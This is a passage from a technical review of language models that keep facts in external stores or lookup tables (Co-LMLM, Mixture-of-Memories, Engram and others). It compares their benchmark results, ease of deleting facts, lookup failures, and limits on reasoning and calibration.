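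| T-REx (completing a statement) | 50.5% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 33.3% |

Co-LMLM and the ordinary model had the same architecture, training text and number of training steps. However, Co-LMLM used more compute because it also processed the paired questions, and more storage because it had a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. Co-LMLM beat the ordinary model on all four tests, but the ordinary model with search added did better than Co-LMLM on two of them.

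Moving facts out of the main network did little harm to general language understanding. Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% on five tests, and the ordinary model averaged 55.0%. In a smaller experiment that used only Wikipedia as training text, Co-LMLM scored 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%.

With the store switched off, Co-LMLM still completed a third of the T-REx statements correctly, so some facts remain in its weights. The fall in its scores doesn't prove that the other facts are missing from the weights, because the researchers switched off the store by preventing the model from producing its marker, which may have disrupted its recall. Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the earlier version didn't learn the omitted answers. Its prediction error on those answers stayed high throughout training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning quickly reduced it.

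Deleting a fact from an external store is much easier than removing it from ordinary weights. Feldman and colleagues taught Co-LMLM about invented authors, then deleted the facts about some of them from the store. On questions about those authors, a statistical test could not distinguish Co-LMLM from a model that had never learned about them. Deleting the facts did not lower Co-LMLM's general scores, but a method that removed the same facts by further training did reduce general scores.

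### A frozen model with a writable store

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), released in October, leaves an existing model's weights unchanged and adds two neural modules, with about 1.8 billion weights in total, trained to imitate a search of Wikipedia. For each token, a small router sets how the modules' predictions are mixed with those of the frozen model.

Facts that may need updating go into a separate list of questions and answers. The system finds the entry closest to the user's question, and a gate estimates the chance that its answer is right. If the gate accepts the entry, the probability of each possible next token becomes

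p = 0.2 × p_mix + 0.8 × p_store

Here p_mix is the routed mixture, and p_store is 1 for the next token of the stored answer and 0 for all others. The system therefore always outputs the stored answer when it picks the most probable token at each step. If the gate rejects the entry, the system uses p_mix alone.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions. The table gives average scores.

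| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Further pre-training of all weights | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| LoRA | 32.3 | 29.9 |
| Search, with passages added to the prompt | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 37.1 | 36.8 |

Mixture-of-Memories scored at least as high as the original model on all five sets. Further pre-training of Mistral raised its score on one set of trivia questions by 4.8 points but lowered it on another by 8.5. Part of Mixture-of-Memories' advantage may come from its data, because its store held question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks' training data, while further pre-training and search used Wikipedia.

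An earlier study, *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025), matched the number of added weights more closely. It attached a single module of the same general kind to Mistral 7B and compared it with a LoRA add-on of equal size. The module averaged 36.1 on the same five sets, while LoRA averaged 32.3. This suggests that a separate module can store new knowledge better than changes to the existing weights can. But the module learned from a search system's predictions, so the two methods also differed in what they were trained to predict.

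Updating the store worked almost perfectly in a small test. For each base model, Lu and colleagues added answers to the store for 200 questions that the system had got wrong. The system then answered 100% of them correctly with Llama and 99.5% with Mistral. One of 400 previously correct answers changed, to a wrong release year for the film *Call Me by Your Name*. The researchers asked each updated question in exactly the words they had stored, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles rephrasing.

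The system was also slower than the frozen model, generating 35 tokens per second compared with 53. Training the added parts took about 1,800 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips.

### A comparison at equal size

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, made the best-matched comparison. They started with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. They cut these blocks from 72 to 55 per layer and used the freed weights for a lookup table called Engram. The table supplies stored information about the last two or three tokens, and a gate controls how much of it the network uses. Both versions had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

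The lookup table helped mostly with tasks other than recalling rare facts. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on the reasoning puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard and by 3.0 on MMLU, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table saves the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". The fifth layer of the network with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one, so the later layers may have been free for harder work. That would make the network more efficient without necessarily reducing interference between facts and behaviour.

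### Would these models follow instructions or admit doubt?

None of the studies of hierarchical memories, limited-memory models, Mixture-of-Memories or Engram compared its design with a single network on instruction-following, calibration or response to correction. Most tested base models not tuned to follow instructions. Mixture-of-Memories gained 2 to 3 points on TruthfulQA, but that test measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

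Some details of the designs give reason for doubt. On three of the question sets, the gate in Mixture-of-Memories accepts a stored answer if it estimates at least a 35% chance that the answer is right. The formula then gives each token of that answer a probability of at least 80%. These probabilities would be too high as a measure of confidence in doubtful entries, and the gate's estimate might be a better guide.

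Co-LMLM can still guess as well. If no entry is similar enough to its query, it answers from its weights.

Instruction tuning might even break the lookup. The keys in Co-LMLM's store are internal states from before any tuning. Fine-tuning changes these states, so the tuned model's queries might no longer match the right keys. The facts would still be in the store, but the model would have trouble retrieving them. Feldman and colleagues describe adapting the store to a fine-tuned model as an important open problem.

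### What can go wrong with a lookup

A model with an external store has to learn when to use it. When Feldman and colleagues forced Co-LMLM to look something up before answering, its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 43.3% on TriviaQA and from 50.6% to 53.3% on PopQA. On PopQA, this corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. Lu and colleagues had a related problem when their router controlled the writable store. They had trained the router while the store was empty or nearly empty, and it had learned not to use the store. The full store added only about 1 point to scores, compared with about 8 when a separate gate controlled it.

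The lookup can also return the wrong fact. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA. In 32 of them, the model started a lookup at the right point but did not retrieve the answer. When given the question of who directed the film *The Photo*, for example, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and a description of a photography magazine. In another 12, it never tried to look up the relevant fact. Lu and colleagues expect wrong matches to become more common as their own store grows, because more entries could match each question.

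A correct lookup can still fail if the model answers from facts that remain in its weights, much as a model may ignore a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. This was probably rare in Co-LMLM, since only one of the 45 errors involved a correct fact that the model failed to use. But the store was built from text the model had trained on, so its facts seldom conflicted with those in the weights. Conflicts would be more likely after someone updated the store.

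Finally, storing facts outside the main network requires deciding which pieces of text count as facts. Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark up 60,000 documents, then trained two smaller models to mark up the rest. In a check of 790 of the resulting annotations, about 76% were entirely correct. Some of the faulty ones revealed a fact in the accompanying question, which could teach the main network information it was supposed to look up.

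### Reasons to keep facts in the network

A model sometimes needs a fact before anything prompts it to look that fact up. Suppose a user shares a letter that Napoleon supposedly wrote in 1830. A model with the date of Napoleon's death, 1821, stored in its weights may detect the problem while reading. Co-LMLM looks up facts only as it writes, so it would have to start writing about Napoleon's death before it could retrieve the date.

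Combining facts is also harder when each one requires a separate lookup. Zhao and colleagues say their design doesn't currently cover questions that require several steps of reasoning. Mixture-of-Memories gained only about 2 points on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions. Its store supplies one complete answer to copy, so it can't combine two entries.

Cheng and colleagues also found a limit to how much of a network should be storage. They varied the share of the model's spare weights (those it doesn't use for a given token) assigned to the lookup table. Prediction error was lowest when the table had 20–25% of these weights. At about 60%, the model did no better than one without a table. They concluded that memory cannot replace computation.

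A network may also need some knowledge before it can use a store well. Pouransari and colleagues measured 46.7% common-knowledge accuracy when they trained the 160-million-weight anchor and its bank together from the start. Accuracy was 48.7% when they trained the anchor alone first and then added the bank, using the same total amount of text.

Reasoning may still require fewer facts than large models now store. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight model on only 40 billion distinct tokens, and it solved 84.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They propose combining such a model with a separate store of facts, but have not yet built the combined system. Their training data included a large collection of rewritten Wikipedia knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well a model could reason with most of its facts stored elsewhere.
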